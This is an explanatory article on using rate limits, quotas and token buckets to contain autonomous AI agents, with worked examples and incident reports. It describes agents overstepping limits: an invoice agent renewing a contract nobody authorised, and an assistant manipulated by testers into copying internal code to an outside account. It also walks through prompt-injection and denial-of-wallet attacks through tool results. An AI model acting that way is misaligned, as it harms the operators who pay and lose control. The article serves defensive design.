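# Rate limits and quotas as a containment layer for autonomous AI agents

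## What rate limits and quotas do for an AI agent

A rate limit caps how many requests a program may make to a service in a given time. A quota caps its total use over a longer period. Network engineers have long used both to stop one customer's software from overloading shared machines. Companies that run AI agents now also use them to limit how many times an agent can repeat an action it has permission to take. An agent allowed to send an email is usually allowed to send ten thousand, and a cap on volume is the simplest way to prevent that.

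An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. Other business software also runs unattended, but its developers fixed its steps in advance. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security teams, compares how the two handle an invoice. Conventional software checks the invoice against set rules and stops at anything outside them. An agent reads the invoice together with related correspondence, chooses which tools to use and adapts when something is missing. The number of steps depends on what the model finds, so nobody can tell from the code how many requests the agent will make.

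The model only produces text. It can affect anything else only through tool calls, each of which is a request to an outside function, such as one that sends an email or queries a database. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of an open standard for connecting models to outside functions, gives the example of a weather tool. The tool has a name, `get_weather`, and a schema, a formal description of its inputs, which in this case are a single piece of text giving the location. A call consists of the name and an input such as "New York", and the reply contains the temperature and the conditions. An email tool works the same way but takes a recipient, a subject and a body.

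The host is the software that runs the agent, keeps its history and decides whether to make the next model call. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full conversation and gives each tool server only the part it needs. OpenAI calls this layer a harness and warns that a harness does not by itself isolate the agent. In each round of a loop, the host sends the history to the model, the model returns a tool call, and the host passes the call on and adds the result to the history. The loop has no built-in limit on the number of rounds, so it continues until the model responds without a tool call or a person or another program stops it.

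### The path of a tool call

When a customer-support agent's model generates a request to email a customer about a late parcel, a well-guarded system first sends the request to a gateway, a checkpoint outside the agent through which its model calls and tool calls pass. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, sells one, which its *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway* describes as a single entry point between agents and their tools, other agents and models. Because the gateway is a separate program, a misleading web page that changes the model's requests cannot change the gateway's request counter. The gateway can also hold the login details for the mail service, an arrangement that AWS's *Core concepts for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway* calls a credential provider. If the agent has no copy of those details, it can't send mail without going through the gateway.

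The gateway first checks identity, using a signed token in the request to confirm that the caller is the support agent. The token doesn't show whether the email is sensible. The gateway then checks format by confirming that the tool exists and that the inputs match its schema. An email with a malformed address fails this check, and the gateway returns the error to the model, which can correct the address and try again.

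The third check is whether a policy permits this agent to use this tool, perhaps only for certain recipients. Many such policies are designed to ignore earlier requests. InfoQ (2026) explains that Cedar, a policy language from AWS, evaluates one request at a time and returns the same decision for the same request, whatever happened in between. Auditors like this because they can work out any decision from the request and the policy alone. But it also means that a policy that allows one email will allow a thousand identical ones.

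The identity, format and permission checks each evaluate a single request in isolation. The volume limit comes next and is the first check to take earlier requests into account. It tracks recent use for each key, which is the identity it counts against, such as a user, an agent, a task or a tool. If one more email would exceed the cap, the gateway rejects it. A request needs both permission and spare allowance. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a software layer underneath agents, a budget limits how much otherwise admissible work may run but doesn't authorise any of it.

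If the email clears the volume limit, the tool sends it, and no limit can then call it back. The last step is to log the request. OpenAI says the log should record at least whom the agent acted for, the agent and the task, the action and its destination, the gateway's decision, and the result. For volume limits, it is important to record both attempted requests, which are everything the agent tried, and admitted requests, which are those the limit let through. If someone reads only the admitted requests, an agent in a runaway loop may appear to be working normally.

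The Model Context Protocol requires tool servers to take several of these steps. They must validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls, though the rate-limit requirement is a four-word list item that specifies no number. A July 2026 revision moved the tool's name into the header of each web request, so a rate limiter can count calls by tool without opening the message (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The revision also removed sessions, so the limiter has to find the key it uses to count calls in the request itself.

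Not all gateways follow this order. AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* describes a gateway that applies the rate limit before the permission policy, so a request that the policy would refuse still uses up allowance. An agent that keeps asking for something forbidden can use up the allowance it needs for its permitted work. AWS suggests setting a rate limit of zero for callers the policy would block, so that their requests are rejected before they use anyone's allowance.

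### Spike limits, quotas and concurrency limits

Apigee, a gateway product from Google, has separate controls for speed and for totals. SpikeArrest is a spike limit, a cap on how fast requests may come, measured over seconds or minutes. It stores no lasting count, and Google Cloud's *Comparing rate-limiting policies* recommends it for protecting the servers behind the gateway from bursts. A quota caps the amount used over a longer period or a whole task. Google recommends Apigee's Quota policy for periods of days, weeks or months, especially where the count has to be accurate.

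Enforcing a limit exactly takes more resources because a large gateway runs on many machines, which all have to share one counter. Google Cloud lets customers save resources by updating the counter with a delay, but warns that a few calls above the limit may then get through. Those extra calls might matter for a tool that moves money, though they hardly matter for a monthly billing plan.

Quotas and spike limits cover each other's gaps. A quota of 10,000 requests a day allows all 10,000 in the first minute, while a spike limit of 10 a second allows 864,000 in a day. *Securing AI Agents at the API Layer* (Jayavel, 2026) applies both controls to agents. The spike limit keeps a tight retry loop from overloading a service within seconds, and the quota stops a subtly faulty agent from carrying out ten thousand plausible operations over an afternoon. Google Cloud advises applying the spike limit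 before the quota, so that a sudden burst does not use up the day's quota.

A quota can also apply to a task instead of a calendar period. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) tests a defence against attacks that exhaust an agent's resources. In its experiments, the gateway limits each run of a task to 100 model calls and 400 tool calls, and a separate deadline ends the run after 35 minutes.

A concurrency limit guards against slow requests by capping how many requests may be open at once. AWS explains that an ordinary request limit counts a call that takes 50 milliseconds the same as one that streams data for 90 seconds. Under a concurrency limit, the long call occupies a slot until it finishes. This helps because a few dozen heavy database queries can tie up a server even when the request rate looks harmless.

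Vendors use "rate limit" and "quota" loosely. AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* describes enforcing quotas for each caller, although the limits run over seconds and minutes. One of Google's quota policies, for the text that models process, can cover a period as short as a minute. Anyone comparing products should go by the period each limit covers rather than its label.

When a request hits any of these caps, the gateway throttles it by delaying or refusing it. On the web, a refusal is usually status code 429, "Too Many Requests", which all four of Apigee's limiting policies return. Jayavel recommends adding a header with the wait time and building the host to treat the refusal as a signal to back off.

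### From sharing capacity to containment

Rate limits and quotas were originally meant to manage traffic. Apigee's *Rate-limiting*, from an older version of the product, explains that they keep traffic from many different client apps within the capacity of the backend servers and prevent any app from taking more than its share. Google Cloud's *SpikeArrest policy* adds that quotas also enforce contracts with developers and partners. In both cases, the limit protects the service's owner and its other customers.

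The people who need protection from an agent often include the person running it. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, gave an open-source agent called OpenClaw access to iMessage early in 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), the agent sent Boyd and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts. A limit designed to protect Boyd's household could have stopped the agent after the first dozen messages, but one designed to protect Apple's servers would not have needed to, because 500 messages are no burden on them.

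Money is the other common loss. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes an agent that retries a failing tool through the night until it has used up its budget for model calls. No attack is involved, and each retry is legitimate. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents of agents overrunning their budgets. Jayavel describes rate limits as changing from traffic management to a safety mechanism, which seems right. The operator of a support agent therefore has to base its email limit on what the agent's job requires, which is much lower than the limit a mail provider sets to protect its machines and other customers.

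Telling an agent to use resources moderately is easier than enforcing a limit in software. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a framework for giving agents fixed resources, calls this soft enforcement. The prompt states how much of the budget remains, and the model may or may not keep to it. With hard enforcement, the software around the model applies the limit between actions, whether or not the model cooperates. This works well for limits on tool calls because the software can halt the agent before the next call goes out.

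This is why volume limits can be used for containment, which means bounding the harm an agent can do before someone stops it, even when nobody knows why it is misbehaving. A programming error, a hostile instruction hidden in a document and a model pursuing an aim its operators never intended can all produce the same stream of requests, and the limit applies equally to each. OpenAI uses a related term, "effective blast radius", for the harm that remains possible with security controls in force. A volume limit reduces that radius only by restricting the number of actions.

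Rate limits do little when a single action is enough to cause harm. They don't ensure that the requests they allow are harmless, or that the agent will correct its behaviour. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor may be approved and the amount within bounds, but the renewal would commit the company to a contract that nobody authorised. Because this takes only one payment, a cap on the number of payments would not prevent it unless the cap were zero.

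The limiter can also fail. If the rate-limiting service behind its gateway is unavailable, AWS lets requests through, and it tells customers not to rely on rate limits alone as a security boundary. AWS also promotes the gateway as the place for limits that hold however an agent behaves. The two statements are compatible because an outage can lift the limit even if the agent can't. Letting traffic through during an outage is sensible when the goal is to share capacity, but it is a poor choice for containment because it removes the limit while the agent is no safer than before.

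### The support agent in numbers

The support agent from the tool call above, which can send email to customers, can serve as a running example. It normally works at a steady pace for eight hours a day. If it falls into a loop, perhaps because the email tool reports an error after each successful send, it can attempt emails far faster until a person notices and stops it.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
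| Normal use | 2 emails a minute, or 960 over an eight-hour day |
| Fastest pace in a loop | 5 attempts a second |
| Time until someone notices and stops the agent | 30 minutes |
| Spike limit | a burst of 20 emails, with a refill of 10 a minute |
| Daily quota | 2,000 emails |

The spike limit works as a store of permits, each good for one email. The store holds at most 20 permits, and the gateway adds 10 a minute until it is full. The quota simply counts the day's emails. Both limits apply to this agent's use of the email tool, and an email must pass both to be sent.

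## Why valid requests can add up to harm

Without a volume limit, the looping support agent sends 9,000 emails in the half hour before someone stops it (5 a second for 1,800 seconds). Each email passes the gateway's other checks because the sender is the right agent, the address is well formed, and the policy lets this agent write to this customer. The text may also be free of errors. The first email tells a customer that a parcel is late, but the next four hundred only repeat it.

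### Checks without memory

The identity, format and permission checks each look at one request alone, and a check of an email's content can work the same way. Such a check can't tell the thousandth identical email from the first, so an operator can't make it refuse the thousandth without also refusing the first. Refusing emails at random doesn't help, because it blocks the same share of useful emails as of unwanted ones.

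This problem arises wherever the harm of one request depends on other requests. In the simplest case, small harms add up. Suppose each surplus email costs the company 10 cents in fees and complaints. The 9,000 emails cost $900, but a check that evaluates each email separately can only account for 10 cents. If the operator sets the threshold below 10 cents, the agent can't do its ordinary work.

Sometimes requests that are harmless individually do damage together. An SC Media series on security risks in language models describes attackers who replicate a model by sending it carefully crafted queries. The provider is willing to sell each answer, but a buyer with enough answers can train an imitation of the model.

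Security specialists classify this attack as "unbounded consumption", a category that also includes running up unsustainable bills on pay-per-query services. The term comes from OWASP (2026), an open-source security community that publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. Unbounded consumption ranks sixth in the 2026 edition, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, is still first. The two risks overlap because an injected instruction can start the excessive use.

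The order of requests can matter more than their number. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, on a company's internal AI assistant for managing code. The testers convinced the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise and gave it access to an outside account on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The assistant then copied sensitive internal code to that account. It had permission to copy code, and GitHub was an approved destination. A volume limit would have done little to prevent this, because a few calls are enough to move a whole code base. To stop the transfer, a check would have needed a record of where the data came from when the assistant sent it out.

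Stolen login details cause trouble for the same reason. Mandiant and Google's threat researchers have warned that criminals are hijacking companies' access to language models. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day in some cases. Each call passes the identity check because the login details are genuine. The sign of theft is that the account suddenly makes far more calls than its owner ever did.

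### Would better content checks be enough?

One reply is that the checks are too crude. A language model could read every email before it goes out and judge whether a sensible employee would send it. It would catch many problems that a format check misses, such as an insulting sentence or a message meant for somebody else. It could also read what tools return and block a web page with instructions to keep searching forever, so fewer loops would start.

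A per-request reviewer would still pass the parcel email. It receives a polite, accurate message about a parcel that really is late, and nothing in the text shows that the customer already has four hundred copies. A more capable model would have no more information than a simple one. The operator could solve this by showing the reviewer the earlier emails, but the reviewer would then no longer be a per-request check. If the host stamped each email with a running number, the reviewer could refuse email number 400, but it would be relying on the host's count.

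Several kinds of check do take earlier actions into account. A duplicate filter stores a fingerprint of each recent email and refuses exact repeats. It would stop the parcel loop at the second copy, unless the model reworded the message each time. A reviewer that reads the agent's whole transcript can recognise a pointless retry even when the wording changes. However, it has more to read with every step and may have no information about what other copies of the agent are doing. An anomaly detector, which compares behaviour with a record of normal behaviour, needs an even longer history.

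A volume limit stores very little data, often just a number and a time for each key, so it takes few resources to run. It counts emails without interpreting them, so changing their wording can't bypass it. For the same reason, it can't separate good emails from bad ones. If a storm delays 3,000 parcels in one day, the support agent's quota of 2,000 will block a thousand notices that customers would have wanted.

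The support agent's model may keep trying the same thing after four hundred attempts, even though the host sends it the full history in every round. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks that run up an agent's costs, offers an explanation. The model chooses its next tool from the state of the task, while only the host has the session's total spending. Unless the host reports that total, the model favours whatever looks like progress, and it can treat the error messages in its history as reasons to try again.

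### An accounting agent and a $50,000 bill

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), which draws on the firm's investigations, describes a costly loop of this kind at a financial-services company. Churchill (2026) retells the case at length in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. The company had an agent reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger and gave it read and write access to internal billing databases. The agent found a corrupted null value, a damaged version of the marker for missing data. It called a formatting tool to handle the record, and the tool failed.

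The agent kept attempting corrections without asking for help, and in under an hour it made more than 15,000 high-cost calls to other software. The loop ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions, even though no attacker was involved.

On average, that is more than four calls a second at roughly $3.30 each. Few managers would question a single $3.30 charge for repairing a ledger, and there would have been no better reason for a per-request price check to reject it. Churchill, who runs a fleet of agents, argues for a ceiling that the software checks before each paid action, and imagines it stopping this agent at call 200. At the average price, the company would have lost about $670 by then.

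A test that fed the agent damaged records might well have exposed the fault. Churchill's claim that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught it is right about tests that imitate attackers. The permission check also deserves more credit. As Churchill points out, an agent that could only propose corrections could not have disrupted live transactions. Narrower permissions would still have left most of the bill.

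Monitoring the bill cannot replace a spending limit, because billing data arrives late. An InfoQ (2026) article on agents with access to cloud accounts reports that AWS's activity log records a model call within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data a day later. AWS can cut off an account automatically when it exceeds a budget, but it checks only when the budget figures refresh. A practitioner cited in the article calculated that someone with stolen login details could spend $14,000 on model calls in the hours before the cut-off took effect. An alarm on the activity log would go off while the calls were still coming in.

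### How retained results multiply the cost

An average of $3.30 per call is high. If the accounting agent was calling a language model, long inputs could explain the cost, because when a loop keeps its history, the operator is charged for that history again at every step.

Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text often a few letters long, and they count both input and output. The model retains nothing between calls, so each new input has to include any earlier tool results the model needs. In some systems the host resends those results, and in others the provider stores the conversation and adds them. Either way, they can count as input again.

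The growth is easy to work out. Let P be the number of tokens in the starting prompt, T the number in each tool result and N the number of model calls. The first call has an input of P. The second has P + T, because it includes the first result, and the third has P + 2T. In general, call number k has an input of P + (k − 1)T. Adding up all N calls gives N lots of P, plus T multiplied by 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (N − 1), a sum that equals N(N − 1)/2:

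total input = N·P + T·N(N − 1)/2

Suppose an agent starts with a 2,000-token prompt and makes 40 calls, each adding a 1,000-token result. If the host retains every result, the prompt accounts for 40 × 2,000 = 80,000 tokens and the results account for 1,000 × 40 × 39 / 2 = 780,000. The total is 860,000 tokens, compared with 80,000 for a host that retains no results.

| Model calls | Input with no results retained | Input with all results retained |
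|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 tokens | 65,000 tokens |
| 40 | 80,000 tokens | 860,000 tokens |
| 80 | 160,000 tokens | 3,320,000 tokens |
| 100 | 200,000 tokens | 5,150,000 tokens |

Doubling the calls from 40 to 80 nearly quadruples the input, because the second term grows with the square of N. This weakens any limit that counts only calls. The cap of 100 model calls in *Bounded Autonomy* would still let an agent with these sizes use more than five million tokens.

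The formula leaves out the model's own messages, which usually stay in the history too. It also assumes that the history can grow indefinitely, but every model has a maximum input length. Once the history reaches that length, the host has to shorten it, and the cost per call levels off near its maximum. Many providers discount input they have recently processed, which lowers the bill, but the number of repeated tokens still grows with the square of the number of calls.

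Zhang and colleagues, who give the same formula, checked the growth in a small experiment. An agent running on GPT-5.5 had to find a document in a three-page search, and they added 400 tokens of padding to some of the results. When they padded only the first result, the next three calls were 404, 407 and 404 tokens longer than in an ordinary run, because the padding stayed in the history and the provider counted it every time. When they padded every result, the excess rose from 404 to 812 and then to 1,214 tokens. These figures come from just two sessions, but they match the formula almost exactly.

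The host could save money by deleting old results, but the agent often needs them. Zhang and colleagues ran sets of 12 tasks with two model providers, Mistral and Groq, and compared keeping old results in full, deleting them, and replacing them with short summaries. In tasks where later results repeated the earlier facts, keeping everything cost 36% more than deletion on Mistral and 22% more on Groq. These increases are far smaller than in the worked example, partly because they include the discount for repeated input. In tasks that depended on earlier results, agents succeeded in only 2 of 12 cases with each provider when the host deleted those results. With summaries, they succeeded in 10 cases with one provider and 11 with the other.

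OWASP's 2026 entry on unbounded consumption lists large-context abuse, which involves long inputs, as one of the risks, according to a developer's blog post, *淺談OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications-Unbounded Consumption* (jj900314, 2026). The post concludes that operators should limit the tokens, computing power and money that each request uses, as well as the number of requests.

### Attacks through tool results

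An attacker can exploit this growth. A denial-of-wallet attack makes the victim pay for excessive computation. Researchers first used the term for attacks on cloud services that bill by use. In the version Zhang and colleagues study, the attacker controls the results of a remote tool that the victim's agent already uses. The attacker can't change the user's task, the host's settings or the list of tools, and has no login details for the victim's model account. The victim's own agent makes all the calls that cost money.

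In one example, a user asks for a report on a data breach, and the agent requests the first page of results from a document search tool. The tool returns a plausible page with some padding and a note that 200 partial matches continue on page 2. The agent requests page 2, and the host adds the first result to the agent's next input. The result passes a format check because it fits the tool's schema and stays on topic. A content filter might flag the note about page 2, but legitimate search tools also offer a next page.

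The study tests six variants of the attack. The table gives costs only for the runs that used models with a listed price.

| Attack | What the tool returns | Median cost | Highest cost | Runs above $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Padding and a request for another call | $1.293 | $3.404 | 14 of 16 |
| Polymorphic | Padding that changes its format and length each time | $1.074 | $2.994 | 12 of 14 |
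| Cross-tool | Results that send the agent from one tool to another | $0.359 | $1.066 | 2 of 3 |
| Stealth | Small results at first, then larger ones | $0.582 | $0.715 | 17 of 19 |
| Output | Requests for long analyses, since output often costs more than input | $0.062 | $0.808 | 1 of 3 |
| Scheduled | Results that grow step by step and always report slightly too little confidence to stop | $0.083 | $1.368 | 5 of 14 |
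| No attack | Ordinary results | $0.014 | $0.025 | 0 of 9 |

Of the 69 priced attacks, 51 cost more than $0.10, while the most expensive ordinary run cost $0.025. For the cross-tool attack, the experimenters also changed the tool descriptions, which gave it an advantage over the others.

In the study's main set of 243 runs on six families of models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, Zhang and colleagues divided the total input of each session by the input of its first call. The highest ratio was 14,293, in a direct attack on Mistral-Large. A short first prompt inflates this ratio. By the formula above, an agent that starts with only 50 tokens and receives results of 1,000 tokens each would reach a ratio of about 14,000 after 38 calls. Ordinary work also produces high ratios, up to 209 in one run on GPT-4o.

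The dollar figures are a better guide to the damage. A $3.40 charge is small, but an operator may run thousands of sessions. At the average costs in the study, a thousand attacked sessions would cost $820, compared with $14 for a thousand ordinary ones. The comparison is rough because the study priced only nine ordinary runs, and they used a different task from the attacks.

Much of the difference came from how long the agent kept running. On Llama-3.3-70B, every direct attack ended within two rounds, and the median one multiplied the first input by 40, slightly less than the 42 of an ordinary run. The stealth attack multiplied it by 386 on average. An attack that behaves normally for the first few rounds can therefore consume more than one that is openly excessive from the start. Some models stop early, but an operator can't count on it, because results varied widely even between repeated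 runs of the same attack.

Zhang and colleagues did not estimate how often attackers gain control of a tool in this way, or explain why they would want to. The attack earns attackers no money directly. However, other research cited by Zhang and colleagues has found many more ways to exhaust an agent's resources. AgentDoS, an automated testing tool by Luo and colleagues, found 36 such weaknesses in 16 of 20 open-source agents.

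Few tool servers guard against valid requests that add up to harm. Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 randomly chosen public projects for the Model Context Protocol and found a working limit on size, rate, repetition or cost in 17 of them, only one of which limited cost. Operators may have set limits elsewhere, for example in a gateway, which an audit of server code would miss. The maintainers of the protocol's Python software closed the researchers' report of the problem, saying that the host application is responsible for limiting what goes back to the model. They have a point, because a tool server has access only to its own calls, while the host has access to the whole session. The researchers' own defences, which run in the host, stopped all 41 recorded attacks that they replayed.

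### A catalogue of overruns

Most of the recorded overruns needed no attacker. *Token Budgets* draws its 63 confirmed incidents from public fault reports by users of open-source software on GitHub. Its author, Sajjad Khan, began with popular agent projects that had at least 1,000 GitHub stars. A project qualified if it had a setting for budgets or token limits, or if the title of a user's report mentioned runaway costs. Khan then searched the reports of 21 projects for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidates.

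The other 47 entries are not incidents. In 28 of them, a project's maintainers acknowledged that a way to limit spending was missing or broken. Another 14 are requests for such a feature, and 5 are borderline. Citing the catalogue as 110 overruns overstates the number of confirmed incidents by about 75%.

Khan sorted all 110 entries by cause. Retry loops are the largest group with 27, followed by costs that the operator could not properly see with 22. Growing context, which the formula describes, and growing storage account for 13 each. In 12 cases the software had no working budget feature. Fan-out, in which one agent hands work to several sub-agents that run at the same time, accounts for 11. Settings that the software silently dropped and the cost of processing images and other media account for 6 each.

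These counts are uncertain because a second person sorted the entries independently and agreed only moderately with the first, with a kappa of 0.44 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Agreement was much higher, at 0.837, on what sort of report an entry was, such as a fixed bug, an unfixed bug or a feature request. Causes were harder to sort because they overlap. A retry loop that retains every error message is also a case of growing context, and if nobody noticed the cost, it might go into a third group. Khan calls the grouping exploratory. It is good evidence that retry loops recur across projects, but weak evidence that they are twice as common as growing context.

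The catalogue can't show how common overruns are either. Khan chose projects partly because their users had complained about costs, then searched for more complaints. The catalogue also leaves out private incidents and commercial platforms. To check for selection effects, Khan took a separate group of 20 popular agent projects without filtering for cost problems and found relevant reports in 12 of them. That makes it less likely that the first search had just found a few unlucky projects. But only one person judged these reports, often from a title and a first comment, and the result doesn't show what share of agents or tasks overrun.

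The losses in the catalogue vary widely. A fault in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, cost one user $235 in four days. Another user reported about $2,150 in unintended charges, the largest loss listed. In a third case, a component meant to observe an agent's work used up to 2 million tokens in a single call, which a limit on the number of calls would not have prevented.

Developers often fixed these faults quickly, sometimes on the day they were reported. But Khan found no case in which anyone had prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it. The search was very unlikely to find one, because a user whose agent stops at its limit has little reason to report a runaway bill.

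## The spike limit: capping actions per second or minute

The rule "at most 10 emails a minute" is incomplete because it doesn't specify how the minute is measured. A gateway could count emails within each clock minute, count them over the 60 seconds before each new email, or release one permit every six seconds. Nobody would notice the difference at the support agent's normal pace of two emails a minute, but if the agent gets stuck in a loop, the choice affects how many emails go out and how quickly.

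### Counting in windows

The simplest method is the fixed window. For each key, the gateway stores a count and the current window's start time. When a request arrives, the gateway resets the count to zero if a new window has started. If the count is below the limit, the gateway adds one and admits the request. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (Guan, 2026) puts the storage at 16 bytes per key.

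A burst of actions can exceed the intended rate if it spans the boundary between two windows. Cloudflare's *Rate limiting*, part of its AI gateway manual, gives the example of a limit of ten requests per ten minutes, starting at 12:00. An application sends ten requests at 12:09 and ten more at 12:11. All 20 pass because the count resets to zero at 12:10. Similarly, if the support agent has a limit of 30 emails a minute and its loop starts six seconds before the minute ends, it can send 60 emails in 12 seconds.

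A sliding window, which Guan calls a rolling window, fixes this problem. The gateway stores the time of every admitted request. When a new request arrives, the gateway deletes the times that are older than the window, counts the rest and admits the request if the count is below the limit. No period of that length can then contain more requests than the limit. This takes more memory than the fixed window. For a million users with a limit of 100 requests each, Guan calculates 800 megabytes instead of 16, but the difference would be negligible for a company with a few dozen agents.

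A sliding window enforces the total exactly but doesn't control how quickly the agent reaches it. Under a limit of 30 a minute, the looping support agent sends 30 emails in six seconds, waits for the old entries to expire and then sends 30 more, reaching 900 in half an hour. Guan's version also spreads requests out by enforcing a minimum interval between them.

It also matters whether refused attempts count toward the limit. Guan's pseudocode records only admitted requests, but according to a note in the same paper, blocked ones count too. If they do, the looping agent sends its first 30 emails and then none, because the previous minute always contains about 300 attempts. This would be harsh on a customer whose software retries slightly too often, but it is arguably better for containing a runaway agent, because the agent stays blocked until it slows down.

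### The token bucket

The support agent's store of permits is a token bucket, a kind of limit that caps the long-run pace and still leaves room for short bursts. The gateway stores only the number of permits and the time of the last update. Nothing has to run between requests, because the gateway can calculate the refill when the next request arrives:

```
permits = b              # the bucket starts full
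last = now()

for each request:
    t = now()
    permits = min(b, permits + r * (t - last))
    last = t
    if permits >= 1:
        permits = permits - 1
        admit the request
    else:
        refuse the request
```

Here b is the burst size, the most permits the bucket can hold, and r is the refill rate. The support agent has b = 20 and r = 10 a minute, or one permit every six seconds. It normally uses two permits a minute and the gateway adds up to ten, so the bucket is nearly always full when a loop begins. The loop attempts an email every 0.2 seconds.

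| Time | Event | Attempted so far | Admitted so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The first email takes one of 20 permits | 1 | 1 |
| 3.8 s | The 20th email goes out, leaving 0.63 of a permit | 20 | 20 |
| 4.0 s | The bucket holds 0.67 of a permit, so the gateway refuses | 21 | 20 |
| 6.0 s | The refill reaches one whole permit | 31 | 21 |
| 12.0 s | The refill reaches one whole permit again | 61 | 22 |
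| 54.0 s | The ninth refilled permit is used | 271 | 29 |
| 60.0 s | The tenth refilled permit is used, as the next minute begins | 301 | 30 |

About 30 of the 300 emails the agent tries to send in the first minute get through. From the fourth second on, it can send only one every six seconds.

This is a case of a general guarantee. Take any period of length T, and let A be the number of requests the gateway admits in it. At the start, the bucket holds at most b permits. During the period, the gateway adds at most rT, or less if the bucket overflows. Each admitted request removes one permit, and the number of permits can never fall below zero. The gateway therefore can't hand out more permits than the bucket held at the start plus those it added:

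A ≤ b + rT

For the support agent, the bound is 20 + 10 = 30 emails in any minute and 20 + 300 = 320 in the half hour before someone stops it. These bounds hold no matter how many emails the agent attempts or when the period begins. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a textbook on computer networks, proves the same result by showing that the number of permits left in the bucket, plus the number sent, minus the number refilled, stays constant as long as the bucket doesn't overflow.

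A sliding window of 30 emails a minute has the same one-minute maximum as the bucket, but it allows 900 emails in half an hour because it restores the whole allowance every minute, while the bucket restores only ten permits.

A token bucket can still allow the double burst. If an operator turns a limit of 30 actions a minute into a bucket that holds 30 permits and refills at 30 a minute, an agent can take up to 60 actions in one minute, the same as under a fixed window. *Planning Ahead Under Rate Limits* (2026), a study of scheduling for fleets of agents, proves that a bucket of size L that refills at L/60 a second will never refuse traffic that stays within L actions in any 60 seconds. An operator can therefore switch from a sliding window to such a bucket without blocking agents that kept within the old limit.

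If the first refusal came s seconds after the bucket was last full, the agent must have tried to use more than the L + Ls/60 units available over that time. But at most 1 + s/60 one-minute windows are enough to cover those s seconds, and each contains at most L units. The agent therefore can't have tried to use more than L(1 + s/60) units, which equals L + Ls/60, so the refusal can't have happened.

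An operator who wants to control both pace and total can require each request to take a permit from each of two buckets. If the support agent also had to draw from a bucket that holds two permits and gains one each second, its first 20 emails would take 18 seconds instead of about four.

### The leaky bucket and the generic cell rate algorithm

A leaky bucket is the inverse of a token bucket. Each request adds one unit, the bucket drains at rate r, and the gateway refuses any request that would make the bucket overflow. The space left always equals the number of permits in a token bucket of the same size and rate, so both admit the same requests.

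Engineers also use the name for a queue that holds excess requests and releases them at a steady pace. Network specialists call this shaping, as opposed to policing, which refuses the excess requests outright. With shaping, the agent doesn't get an error message, but the queue can be dangerous for containment. Suppose a queue with no maximum length releases ten emails a minute while the support agent adds five a second. After half an hour, 300 emails have gone out and 8,700 are waiting. Stopping the agent doesn't stop those emails, so someone also has to empty the queue.

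The generic cell rate algorithm, which comes from an older kind of telephone and data network, gives the same result as the token bucket while storing only one number. It has two settings, the normal spacing between requests, I, and a tolerance for early arrivals, τ. The stored number is the time the next request is due at the normal spacing. If a request arrives more than τ before the due time, the gateway refuses it and leaves the due time unchanged. Otherwise, the gateway admits the request and sets the new due time to I after the old due time or the present, whichever is later.

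The support agent's limit corresponds to I = 6 seconds and τ = 114 seconds. After 20 quick emails the due time is 120 seconds, so the gateway admits the next one at 120 − 114 = 6 seconds, as in the table. The equivalent burst size is 1 + τ/I = 1 + 114/6 = 20. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* prints this formula as (τ + 1)/I, which is right only when I = 1. Lecture slides by Raj Jain of Ohio State University describe a bucket of size I + τ that drains at rate 1, and dividing that size by I also gives 1 + τ/I.

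Quart-Rate-Limiter's *Generic Cell Rate Algorithm*, from the manual of a software library that limits web requests this way, says the method is rare because it is obscure and appears complex. Its weakness, which the token bucket shares, is that it depends on the clock. If a gateway's clock jumps forward by a minute, the support agent gains up to ten permits.

### Smoothing and agents that work in bursts

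By default, Apigee's spike limit divides the rate into equal intervals, so a limit of 30 requests a minute allows only one request every two seconds. According to Google Cloud, a second request within those two seconds fails, and the policy may refuse legitimate requests that arrive close together. This is a token bucket with b = 1, which can't save up unused allowance.

The actual buckets can be larger. According to *Spike Arrest policy*, in the manual for Apigee's older version, the bucket holds 10% of the requests allowed per period, so a limit of 300 a minute has a bucket of 30. In *Spike Arrest Policy Behaviour*, a post on a Google forum, a user who tested that limit reports that up to 32 requests were admitted in a short burst, which is about what a full bucket and a little refill would allow. At ten requests a minute, the 10% rule gives a bucket of one, and smoothing is as strict as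 described.

Smoothing works badly for agents because their requests come in clumps. The model takes a few seconds to produce a response, and one response may contain several tool calls, which the host can send at once. Suppose a delivery van breaks down with twelve parcels on board, and the support agent emails all twelve customers within a few seconds. Even if the agent has sent very little all day, smoothing at ten a minute admits the first email and refuses the other eleven, whereas a bucket of 20 admits them all.

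Under the bound b + rT, adding ten permits to the burst size b allows only ten more emails in the worst half hour, while adding ten a minute to the refill rate r allows 300 more. An operator whose agent works in bursts should therefore increase b before r. Google's Apigee has a sliding-window option that doesn't smooth traffic, but it ties the burst to the rate, so an operator who wants to allow twelve emails at once has to allow twelve every minute.

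### Capping how many requests are open at once

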